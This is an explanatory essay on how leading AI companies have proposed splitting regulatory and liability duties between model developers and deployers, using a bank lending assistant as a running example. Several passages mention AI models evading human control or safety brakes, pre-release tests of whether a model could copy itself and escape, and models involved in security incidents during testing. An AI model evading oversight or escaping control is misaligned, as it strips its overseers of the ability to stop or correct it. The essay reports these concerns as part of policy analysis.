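# How leading AI companies have proposed to divide duties between model makers and deployers

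## Who makes an AI product, and which duties can be divided

An AI product usually passes through several companies. One trains the underlying model, others host it or build it into software, and another uses that software on customers, patients or job applicants. When the product harms someone, each company can say that another was better placed to prevent it. Governments in the United States and Europe have been arguing over how to divide the responsibility, and since 2023 four of the companies with the most at stake, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have proposed ways to do so. Their proposals are hard to judge without knowing what each company does.

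### From the model to the loan officer

Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text how to produce text of its own. It is a foundation model, meaning that it is trained on broad data and can serve many uses, most of them chosen by other people. The company is the *developer* (EU law calls it the provider). A cloud company supplies the computers on which the model runs. A bank then uses the model to build a lending assistant, which the developer did not have in mind. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the model to a particular use. The assistant sends each loan application to the model through an API, a connection that lets the bank's software use a model running on someone else's machines, and gets back a summary, a risk rating and a recommendation. A loan officer reads the recommendation and approves or refuses the loan,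 and the applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* gives nearly the same case, a bank that uses AI for loan decisions, as its stock example of a deployer. BSA is a software industry association, so it has an interest in how duties are divided. It adds a middle role, the integrator, which builds someone else's model into an application for other companies. If the bank had bought its assistant from a financial software firm, that firm would be the integrator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes some chains with several deployers, working in sequence or side by side.

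A firm's role depends on what it does with a particular system, and one firm can have several roles. OpenAI is a developer because it trains models and sells access to them. It is also a deployer because it runs ChatGPT, a public chatbot that uses its own models. Google and Microsoft train models, rent out cloud computing and put AI into their own office software.

The bank's role depends on which definition of a developer applies. Suppose it fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own old loan files. According to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the bank then acts as a downstream developer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions about loans, jobs, housing and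 similar matters, exempts from the developer's role anyone who builds a system for internal purposes and does not offer it to others for such decisions. Under that law, the bank would probably be only a deployer.

### The duties

The labels matter because duties hang on them. Eight duties cover most of what the companies and governments have been arguing about.

| Duty | What it involves in the bank example | Who is able to do it |
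|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Finding out before release whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers | The developer |
| Securing the model | Stopping thieves from copying the model, and outsiders from reading loan files | The developer and the cloud company for the model, the bank for its own systems |
| Documenting limits | Telling the bank what the model does badly and what nobody should use it for | The developer |
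| Testing in the intended use | Running the assistant on past applications to see whether it treats like cases alike | Mainly the bank |
| Human oversight | Giving the loan officer the authority, training and time to overrule the assistant | The bank |
| Monitoring | Watching refusal rates and complaints, and watching for misuse | The bank sees the loans, the developer sees traffic through the API |
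| Reporting incidents | Telling the other companies, and perhaps a regulator, what went wrong | Whoever notices |
| Paying for harm | Compensating an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused | Either company, or both in shares |

The developer can help with monitoring only because the bank uses the model through the API. If the developer had released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the bank could run it on its own machines, and the developer could not monitor or stop that use.

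Several of these duties also depend on one another. Under Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review", the reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation in a few seconds fails that standard. The reviewer must also have enough information about the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, some of which only the developer can supply. NTIA also wanted deployers to tell developers how their systems behave in practice.

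### Duties before harm, liability after it

Seven of the eight duties exist to prevent harm. These include incident reporting, which starts only after something has gone wrong but aims to prevent the next case. The eighth, liability, is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A company may accept many preventive duties while fighting any extension of its liability, or do the reverse.

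Colorado's AI act gives developers and deployers separate duties that apply before any harm occurs. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The developer must give deployers a statement of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, along with instructions for monitoring and human review, and must tell them about material updates. A deployer such as a bank must tell applicants that it uses the system, explain a refusal within 30 days, let applicants correct wrong data and ask for human review, and keep records for three years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these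 duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation.

When a refused applicant sues for discrimination, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only so far as the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The act also voids most contract clauses that would make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct. Completing all its paperwork does not give a company a defence.

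When damages are divided by relative fault, much depends on who bears the loss if one party can't pay. Suppose a court awards the applicant $100,000 and puts 70% of the fault on the bank and 30% on the developer. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the applicant gets $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full sum from the bank, which would then have to seek $30,000 from the developer. Colorado's act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), by contrast, proposed that developers and deployers of systems in continuous use be jointly liable, and that developers be barred from shifting the obligation downstream by contract, because repairing a model already in service often takes both of them.

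The usual argument for imposing duties through both regulation and liability comes from the economics of accident law. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither works well enough alone. Regulators know too little about particular risks to set the right rules, while the threat of a lawsuit deters less when injurers may avoid being sued or lack the money to pay.

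The chance of escaping a lawsuit is high in the bank's case. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes a comment from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that someone with a grievance may not know whether an AI system played any part in the decision. Notices and records help, because what a company must write down before any harm occurs can later become evidence. NTIA left open how the two sets of rules should fit together.

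### What neither side can see

Duties are hard to divide because knowledge and control are split between the developer and the deployer. The developer knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but it has not seen the bank's instructions to the model, lending policy or applicants. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools to businesses, argued to NTIA that the customer, not Salesforce, "knows what has been disclosed to the affected individual."

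Courts generally do not hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) calls foreseeability a "bedrock limitation" on liability, and argues that general-purpose models make harm harder to foresee for two reasons. The developer's work is much further removed from the eventual harm than with a system built for one task, and downstream companies change the product as they adapt it.

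The bank, by contrast, knows its customers but did not build the model and, working through an API, cannot inspect or alter its internals. Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methodology. It still advises banks to understand a vendor's model, validate it and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, so it would not cover the lending assistant. A separate framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions, with headings on vendor risk, human controls, testing and monitoring. Neither document can make a developer disclose its code, data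 or methodology. Even if the bank tests the model carefully at the start, the developer can update it and change the behaviour that the bank tested.

The developer's half of the excuse is weaker than the bank's. A developer cannot foresee every use, but it can foresee common kinds of use, such as lending. It can also ask API customers what they are building and forbid uses in its terms. A rule that ties duties to what the developer intended may reward it for not asking. Under Colorado's act, the developer owes documentation only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions. A developer that sold the bank general-purpose access and said nothing about lending would seem to owe the bank none.

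*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out how hard it would be to prove each company's contribution to a harm if one supplied the data, another trained the model, a third fine-tuned it and a fourth deployed it. It proposes a rule based on American law on toxic waste cleanup, under which each contributor is liable for its share and must itself produce the evidence if it thinks it owes less. That would help an applicant who can see none of the companies' records. It would also expose developers to suits over products they knew little about, so they would probably oppose it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is still uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with harms spread over so many actors.

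### Who knows, who can act cheaply, who can pay

Three tests recur in arguments about where a duty should go. The first is knowledge, which favors giving the duty to whoever can see the risk. The second is cost, which lawyers know as the search for the "cheapest cost avoider". The classic source, Hirschoff and Calabresi's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), would place the loss on the party best able to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The third is ability to pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) counts the possibility that a party could not pay in full for the harm among the main considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. That possibility matters for prevention as well as compensation, because a firm with nothing to lose has little reason to be careful. *Governing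 AI Agents* (2025) combines similar considerations for AI systems that act on their own, looking at a party's access to information, its ability to alter the system, and its technical and financial resources.

Suppose the lending assistant gives lower ratings to applicants with foreign-sounding names, even when their incomes and debts match those of other applicants. The bank is small, the developer is a start-up, and the cloud company is one of the richest firms in the world.

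The bank is best placed to detect the bias, since only it has the loan files and can compare the ratings. If the bias comes from the model, every lender using that model has the same problem, and one correction by the developer would replace hundreds of separate repairs. The duty to fix it would therefore fall to the developer if it were assigned by lowest cost, but to the cloud company if it were assigned by ability to pay, even though the cloud company never saw a loan application and did not help design the model.

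The answers also depend on the facts. If the bias came from the bank's instructions, the bank could fix it by rewriting a paragraph. Even if the bias came from the model, the bank might easily protect its own applicants by removing names before sending applications to the model, but this wouldn't protect other banks' customers.

Ability to pay is the weakest of these tests on its own, because a company can be rich without being at fault or in control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns against separating responsibility from practical control, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would make whoever controls a layer of the system liable for failures in it. It helps to ask these questions about each duty separately. The developer can document the model and the bank can test the assistant on real applications without anyone having to decide which of them is responsible for "the AI". Microsoft's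 2023 layered plan divides duties this way, and the EU's AI Act broadly does too. Paying for harm is harder to divide, because the applicant has suffered one loss and somebody must decide who covers it.

Companies have a stake in how these tests are applied. Norhashim (2026), in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report of a discussion in Singapore, observed that developers may want to limit their liability for how others use their models, while deployers want new markets with as little responsibility as possible. A developer will naturally emphasize the bank's knowledge of its customers, while the bank will emphasize the developer's control of the model, and both will be right.

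### Three kinds of evidence

Readers have to piece together what a company wants from different kinds of records. A company chooses the subject and timing of its policy papers, and it doesn't have to mention its plan's drawbacks or who would be worse off. Such papers show the arrangement the company considers ideal, or at least the one it wants to be associated with.

Testimony and written submissions answer questions that a government has set. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked chiefly about ways to give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are trustworthy, such as audits and assessments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) reports that the request contained 34 questions and drew more than 1,440 comments. About 175 came from organisations, and industry accounted for roughly 48% of those. A company that gave NTIA ten pages on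 testing and one sentence on compensation may have been following the questionnaire. It is fairer to compare its submission with what it later told another official body that asked about similar things.

A company's conduct on bills is harder to fake. A bill has specific wording and penalties, so a company's choice to support, oppose or try to amend it shows what the company will accept. But a company may oppose a bill over a single clause, or because it would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, so its stated reasons matter as much as its position.

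## Policy papers: Microsoft's layered plan and Google's two plans

Google and Microsoft published their first detailed plans for AI regulation on 19 and 25 May 2023, respectively. Microsoft's plan, *Governing AI*, is more detailed about who should do what. In it, the company's president, Brad Smith, argued that the law should follow how engineers build AI products, with separate duties for whoever manages each part.

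### Five layers, three of them regulated

Microsoft described an AI product as a stack of five layers. The bottom layer is data centers full of specialised chips. The second is software that speeds up the training and running of large models, and the third is the model itself, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The fourth is API services, which connect the model to the top layer, the applications that people use. Microsoft wanted duties at the application, model and data center layers.

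Microsoft wanted little new law for applications. A bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it approves mortgages, and Microsoft thought this rule should still apply when the bank uses AI. Nobody should be able to tell a judge that "a machine made me do it." In Microsoft's view, regulators needed staff who understood AI well enough to apply the existing rules.

For the most powerful models, however, Microsoft wanted a new agency to issue licenses, and it endorsed a call for licensing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the week before. Smith later put the idea more loosely at a TechUK conference, where he compared a powerful model to an aeroplane or a bus and said it "probably should get a licence," according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*.

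### What a licence would involve

Microsoft wanted licensing to apply to only a small number of models, and it admitted that they would be difficult to identify. The easiest measure is the amount of computing power used in training. But engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Microsoft therefore proposed starting with a computing threshold and replacing it "in short order" with one based on what a model can do.

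A developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, then assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities, have its own staff and outside experts test it before release, and pass several checkpoints along the way. How widely it could release the model would depend on the risks found and on how well users and regulators could manage them. It would also have to keep monitoring the model after release. None of these conditions concerns compensation for people the model harms.

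Data centers would need a licence of their own, mainly so that the regulator could enforce the first one. Even a developer training a model in secret would need a data center to house and power an enormous number of chips. To get a licence, a data center operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls. It would then help protect the models from theft and exchange warnings about attacks with developers and the regulator. Microsoft also suggested that operators report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

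Microsoft borrowed another set of duties from banking, where "know your customer" rules make banks verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. It wanted three versions for AI:

- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a powerful model must run it only in a licensed data center.
- **Know your customer.** For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer must know who is using the model. That company might be the developer, the application's supplier or the cloud operator.
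- **Know your content.** The public should be able to tell from a label when AI has produced something like a video or an audio recording.

The customer rule is the least finished. Microsoft acknowledged that someone still had to work out which company should collect and keep which customer data.

### Brakes for power grids and traffic lights

Microsoft separately proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. It based the idea on the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854 by having the cable cut above a crowd.

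Suppose a city uses AI to run its traffic lights. Under Microsoft's plan, the government would first decide whether the system was risky enough to need a brake, meaning a way to disengage the AI when it misbehaved. If it was, the system would have to include one, and the city would have to monitor the system and test it regularly. The city could run the system only in a licensed data center, whose operator would be able to step in if the city's own controls failed. A city or a utility could qualify for a license itself, as could a big cloud company.

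Microsoft wasn't consistent about who should build the brake. Smith's foreword gives the job to operators, while the detailed proposal gives it to "system developers." After an accident, the city and its software supplier could each cite the plan to argue that the other was responsible.

Microsoft also addressed the obvious objection that a sufficiently capable AI might get around its brakes. It answered that outside experts had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human control and had found that neither was capable enough. This was a fair answer in May 2023, but it depended on the models of the time being weak.

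### The bank under Microsoft's plan

The lending assistant from the previous section shows how the layers fit together.

| Layer | Company | Before the assistant goes into use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The bank | Make sure the assistant will not lead to unlawful discrimination | Answer for every lending decision under existing law |
| Model | The developer, if its model is above the threshold | Notify the regulator of the training run, assess and test the model, get a licence | Monitor the model and check that its safeguards work |
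| Data center | The cloud company | Get a licence by meeting security and safety standards | Protect the model, share warnings of attacks, report large training runs |

If lending counted as a sensitive use, the company that sold the bank access to the model, whether the developer or the cloud company, would also have to know that the bank was its customer. Although American authorities list financial services as a critical infrastructure sector, the assistant wouldn't need a safety brake. Microsoft wanted brakes only for AI that controls how infrastructure operates, and the assistant only makes recommendations to a loan officer.

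If the assistant marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, as in the earlier example, all the relevant duties fall on the bank. The developer's tests are for dangerous abilities, and a model can pass them all and still be biased when it assesses loan applications. If the model is below the threshold, the developer doesn't need a licence. Microsoft promised to share its best practices and tools with customers, but this was its own commitment, not a proposed legal duty for every developer.

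### Is the application the only place to test?

Microsoft said it left so much to the bank because "in many circumstances" people can identify and test for a system's effects on particular groups before launch only at the application level.

This is largely true, since the developer cannot see the bank's lending policy, instructions or applicants. But it can still test the model for the underlying tendency. It could invent a few hundred loan applications, make two copies of each that differ only in the surname, and compare the model's ratings. This would show whether the model treats the names differently, though not how many people a particular bank would turn away, and the developer could do it before it had any customers.

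Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for others to share, made a broader objection in June 2023. It was responding to NTIA's request for comments rather than to Microsoft, but the objection applies to this part of the plan. *AI Policy @🤗* argues that choices at every stage of development shape a system's effects, and that checking only at deployment encourages "surface-level compliance" while deeper problems go unnoticed until they have done serious harm. A bank under pressure to pass a test might remove the names from its applications and get acceptable numbers, but the model could still pick up on the applicant's neighbourhood or school, and the bank could not retrain it.

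The two companies disagree less than it seems. Hugging Face conceded that nobody can fully predict a system's effects from the choices made during development, which is a good reason to test the application as well. Microsoft wanted checks on powerful models before release, but it aimed them at catastrophes and left everyday harms such as biased lending to the last company in the chain. A better rule would require the developer to test for bias with invented cases and hand over its results, and require the bank to test with its own files.

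Microsoft had a commercial interest at every layer. It had built the data center in Iowa where OpenAI trained GPT-4, it sold access to GPT-4 through its Azure cloud service, and it made applications such as Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. The plan would therefore have imposed duties on Microsoft as well as on other companies. But Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, and it could absorb the cost of two kinds of license far more easily than a start-up could. Restricting powerful models to licensed data centers would also have favored companies that owned large, secure ones. Microsoft anticipated this objection and said that developers could choose among several licensed suppliers or build their own data centers, though only very rich developers could do the latter.

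### Google in 2023: rules for uses

Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* recommended that the regulators already overseeing each industry explain how their existing powers applied to AI. Six days later, Microsoft quoted this recommendation with approval. Google's paper did not propose a licence or a new agency for powerful models.

Google wanted extra rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning those intended for applications that could seriously harm people or property, or endanger access to essential services. These systems would need a risk assessment by independent experts, who could be the company's own employees. They would also need documentation of their intended uses, known inappropriate uses and known risks, with advice for "independent deployers" on managing those risks.

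The bank in the example needs that documentation, which Microsoft's licence conditions didn't include. Whether the bank would get it depends on whose intention counts. If loans count as an essential service, a software firm that sold ready-made lending assistants would clearly have to supply it. But the developer of the general-purpose model inside the assistant could say it had never intended the model for lending. Colorado's 2026 act leaves a similar gap. Google also spoke of penalties for "non-compliant deployments", with a chance to fix problems first, which suggests it expected enforcement to start with deployers.

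Google asked governments to clarify who might be liable when someone misuses an AI system. It named researchers, creators, implementers and end users as candidates but didn't say which of them should be liable. The request appears among Google's proposals for encouraging innovation, next to copyright and privacy, so Google seems to have seen unclear liability mainly as an obstacle to business, rather than as a problem for people who don't know whom to sue.

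### Google in 2026: a regulator for frontier developers

Three years later, Google proposed something much closer to Microsoft's model layer. Its June 2026 paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, splits AI policy into one regime for the most capable models and another for everything else.

For frontier models, Google wanted a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. One precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which uses fees from American stockbrokers to police them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FARO could write binding rules for its members, subject to the agency's veto. It could also pay salaries high enough to attract people who understand frontier models. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives.

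A common worry about such bodies is that the regulated companies end up running them, and the worry is stronger for a FARO. The stockbrokers' regulator has thousands of member firms, but a FARO might have only a handful, so it would depend much more on each member's money and goodwill. Preventing members from taking control would depend largely on how willing the federal agency was to use its veto.

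A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggested an initial criterion of 10^26 operations, meaning the individual calculations that computers perform during training. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need just under four months to reach that total. Google considered the number of operations a poor measure of risk and wanted to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model could help substantially with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Microsoft had proposed the same two steps in 2023 and had hoped to take the second one soon, but the industry was still on the first step in 2026.

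Each member would publish a safety framework that set out levels of risk and what it would do at each level, how it would protect unreleased models, and how it would respond to serious incidents. Before releasing a substantially new model, the member would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. Independent auditors would check every year whether it had followed the framework.

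At first, auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own rules, so a company with lax rules could pass easily. Google wanted audits against common standards later, once such standards existed. Companies could also respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. Confidentiality makes sense because thieves could use a report on weak security, but it also means that the bank would never see the report on its supplier.

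Google wanted the FARO to verify companies' practices before they launched frontier models, but it didn't say whether the FARO could stop a launch if it disagreed with a company's attestation. That power would make the arrangement work much like a licence, whereas without it developers would mostly be vouching for themselves.

Even so, the change for developers is large. In 2023, the main new rules Google proposed applied to a model only if someone intended it for a risky use, but in 2026 Google accepted duties that would depend on a model's abilities, regardless of its intended use.

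Much less changed for deployers. Google still held that anything illegal without AI is illegal with it, and that governments should apply existing law to AI's outputs. It asked for some new federal rules on everyday AI, such as protections for children who use chatbots and hidden watermarks in AI-made images, video and audio, but none of these would affect a bank's lending assistant. If anything, the bank would get less help than under the earlier plan, because the 2026 paper has nothing like that plan's documentation for independent deployers or its independent assessment of high-risk uses. Google didn't say it had abandoned either idea. On liability, Google now listed how to "assign responsibility" among the new problems that AI poses for old law, but still offered no answer.

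### Does Microsoft still want licences?

Microsoft still wants something like a licence, at least for the release of frontier models, although Smith now describes it in other words. He set out his latest position in a BBC interview in October 2026. As reported by Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, he wants government evaluators to sign off on frontier models before release, and considers this the most important of his proposals. This would in effect be a licence, because a company could not release a model without government approval. Smith again compared frontier models to aircraft, which need certification before they can carry passengers, and said that voluntary pledges were no longer enough.

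Two parts of the 2023 plan, permission to train a model and a separate licence for data centers, are missing from the reports of what Smith said. This may not mean much, since an interview covers less than a long policy paper. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a new legislative plan to replace the 2023 one. No title in *Responsible AI*, Microsoft's list of its posts on the subject from November 2025 to October 2026, announces one. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as leading developers with blueprints for federal legislation, and did not mention Microsoft.

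Smith may also have had a tactical reason to avoid the word. In June 2026 the US government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and critics called the result a licensing system without published rules. Smith told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that the government had been right to act on a security risk and that frontier models need assessment before release. But he complained that companies couldn't plan without clear rules and that officials had only one blunt tool.

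Microsoft still proposes a safety brake, but the case for it has changed. In 2023 Microsoft could point out that the best models were unable to evade human control. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) notes that by October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Smith still wants one brake with the company that runs the model and another in the cloud. According to Constantin, Smith would also require companies to notify anyone whose systems an AI agent breaks into, much as they must notify victims of a data breach.

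That same month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, addressed deployers in an essay described in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). He advised companies to assume that any advanced model they use could be compromised, and wrote that a supplier's assurances do not relieve them of responsibility. He said they should decide for themselves what a model may access, keep tamper-proof records of what it does, test the whole system continually, and always be able to shut the model down mid-task.

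This advice is sensible for the bank, but following it would take a lot of work. The bank could limit the assistant's access to loan files and switch it off when something looked wrong, but it couldn't find out why the model was biased against certain surnames. As Nadella acknowledged, companies can't trace a model's behaviour back to its training data or parameters. He wants companies to keep these controls in software outside the model. When he recommended a similar layer of software in July, so that companies could switch between AI suppliers, Fortune (2026) pointed out that Microsoft sells such software.

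## Testimony and written submissions to governments

On 16 May 2023, nine days before Microsoft published its plan, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that governments should regulate companies like his. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and well-known critic of the AI industry. Several senators asked who should pay when AI causes harm, a subject on which Microsoft's and Google's policy papers offered little.

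### OpenAI: a licence and shared responsibility

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested requiring a licence or registration to develop and release models above a certain level of ability. Their developers would have to test them, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. Altman asked for no new duties for companies that build products on the models. He also explained that testing before release could not catch everything. OpenAI "can't anticipate every beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure," partly because its models try to follow whatever instructions people give them. OpenAI therefore released models gradually and offered the best ones only through its own services and API, where it could watch for misuse and act on it.

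At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman wanted an agency to grant and revoke licences, tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape. All three rules would apply to the developer.

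Altman was much vaguer about liability. Senator Dick Durbin asked what Congress should learn from Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman replied that companies like OpenAI bear a lot of responsibility, as do the people who use their tools and those who build products on them. He said he didn't yet know the right answer. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. Senator Josh Hawley later proposed a federal law giving people harmed by generative AI the right to sue. Altman said he thought they already could, but agreed that clearer laws would be good.

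A month later, in his written answers to *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) told Durbin that AI services, the companies that build on them, and users should share responsibility "for the choices that they each control." He said the law should consider what each had deliberately done, including whether the developer had clearly said which uses it allowed or built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored the rules or worked around the safeguards.

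This works well enough for misuse. If a fraudster tricks a model into writing fake invoices, a court should compare the developer's safeguards with the fraudster's tricks. It helps much less with the bank's lending assistant. Suppose the bank follows every rule in the developer's terms and the model still marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. Nobody intended this or broke a rule, so Altman's questions give no reason to hold one company more responsible than the other. The "or" in the first question could matter too, because publishing a list of forbidden uses costs far less than building safeguards.

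Altman also warned that badly designed liability rules could lead developers to disclose less about their products. The risk is real, because an applicant's lawyer could use a published warning to show that the developer knew about a problem. But the bank needs that warning to prevent the harm.

### IBM: regulate the use

IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach Montgomery called "precision regulation." Congress would define high-risk uses, and companies would have to assess how their systems performed in those uses, including any bias. People would also have to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Montgomery told Graham that "some" AI tools might need a licence and that she saw no need for a new agency. She later told Senator Cory Booker, however, that she could imagine needing a specialised one.

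If Congress listed lending as a high-risk use, IBM's plan would protect the bank's applicants better than OpenAI's. Someone would have to check the assistant for bias, and a decent check would reveal the problem with surnames, which OpenAI's licensing test for self-copying would miss. Montgomery also gave the hearing's clearest answer on who is responsible in such a case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she said that a company that discriminates in granting credit because it relied too much on an AI tool is already responsible for that today.

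IBM's plan to regulate uses of AI is weak against some harms that OpenAI's plan addresses well. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that rules around uses are hard to write because people can use the same tool to write a joke or to commit election fraud. IBM's plan also calls for impact assessments, which a terrorist asking a chatbot about pathogens would not file. The two plans mostly deal with different harms, and Congress could have adopted both.

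Under IBM's plan, much of the work of complying would have fallen on its customers, because IBM sells AI to other businesses. OpenAI proposed rules that would apply mainly to itself and a few rivals. This raised a suspicion that the rules would keep new rivals out, although the proposal looks more generous than IBM's.

### Would licences protect the leaders?

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Marcus named regulatory capture. He said the government might impose requirements that only big companies could afford and achieve little else. Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, added that an agency without enough money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' own scientists.

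Altman agreed about the danger to small companies and had raised it before Marcus did. He wanted to limit licensing to the most capable models, so that the pressure would fall on OpenAI, Google and a few others, while start-ups, researchers and open-source developers worked under lighter rules. Computing power would be the easiest basis for the threshold, but he preferred to base it on what a model can do. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested models that could help create new biological agents and models that could influence a person's behavior or beliefs.

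The second example, a threshold based on persuasion, might have covered models that were already on the market, even though Altman told Hirono that licensing was not meant for what models could do at the time. Altman had already told Hawley that models' ability to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus cited an early study in which people's views changed after they used an opinionated language model.

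The following month, OpenAI proposed a better threshold in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). A developer could need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe." A start-up a year behind the leaders might then need no licence, because someone else would already have shown that models of that ability were safe. The threshold would also rise automatically as the technology improved.

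This answers much of the incumbency objection, but a start-up would still need a licence just as it tried to overtake the leaders. Someone would also have to decide when a model counted as safe, and most of the people qualified to judge might work for the companies that held licences. This is the problem Blumenthal raised, and a higher threshold makes it worse because the agency would have fewer companies to learn from.

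Licensed developers would have to assess risks before release and use the best available security. OpenAI also thought licensing suppliers of computing power could help with enforcement, an idea Microsoft had included in its plan for data centers.

OpenAI proposed no new legal duties for deployers. It pointed to existing law in fields such as medicine and employment, and to its own usage policies, which apply to everyone who uses its models. It trains its models to refuse some requests, uses software and human reviewers to find violations, and can warn, suspend or ban offenders. These policies can work faster than any court, but they are terms that OpenAI sets for its customers and can rewrite. Someone refused a loan, for example, has no contract with OpenAI and would usually have no way to enforce them.

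### Anthropic: who should expect to pay

Anthropic also replied to NTIA in June 2023. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) covers deployers in more detail, but still gives most duties to developers. Before starting a large training run, a developer would have to register it confidentially with its own government, perhaps giving the model's size, the computing power, a safety plan and a procedure for halting the run. Anthropic suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations for the time being, the same figure Google chose three years later. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would have to let outsiders "red team" it, meaning attack it to find its weaknesses. If the model proved too risky and the safeguards inadequate, the developer would have to halt the release and notify regulators.

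Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders were not ready to take on pre-release testing. Nearly all the people who were good at red teaming language models worked for AI labs, and Anthropic's outside evaluator, the Alignment Research Center, still relied heavily on help from lab staff. Anthropic therefore wanted high-quality external testing to exist before the government required it for release.

Anthropic opposed any rule that would make developers solely liable, because they can't predict or control everything people do with a general-purpose model. It said that companies building commercial products on a model should expect some liability for their particular uses, and that companies deploying AI have a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Each party's share of the liability could depend on how much the model had been customised, including with new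 data, how carefully customers and users had been vetted, and the final use.

The bank would probably do badly under these criteria. It wrote the assistant's instructions, it may have fine-tuned the model on its old loan files, and it chose a use that can change people's lives. It might even have been breaking its contract, because Anthropic's usage policy at the time prohibited businesses from using its models to determine financial eligibility. (The bank could reply that the loan officer determined eligibility and the model only gave advice.)

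But the ban also weakens Anthropic's argument, because a developer that prohibits a use by name has foreseen it. For such a use, it makes more sense to ask what the developer did to enforce its ban or, if it allowed the use, to make it safer. Anthropic did accept one kind of liability for a developer's own conduct. It wrote that carefully tailored penalties for failing to evaluate models properly and disclose their risks might give companies an incentive to look for problems.

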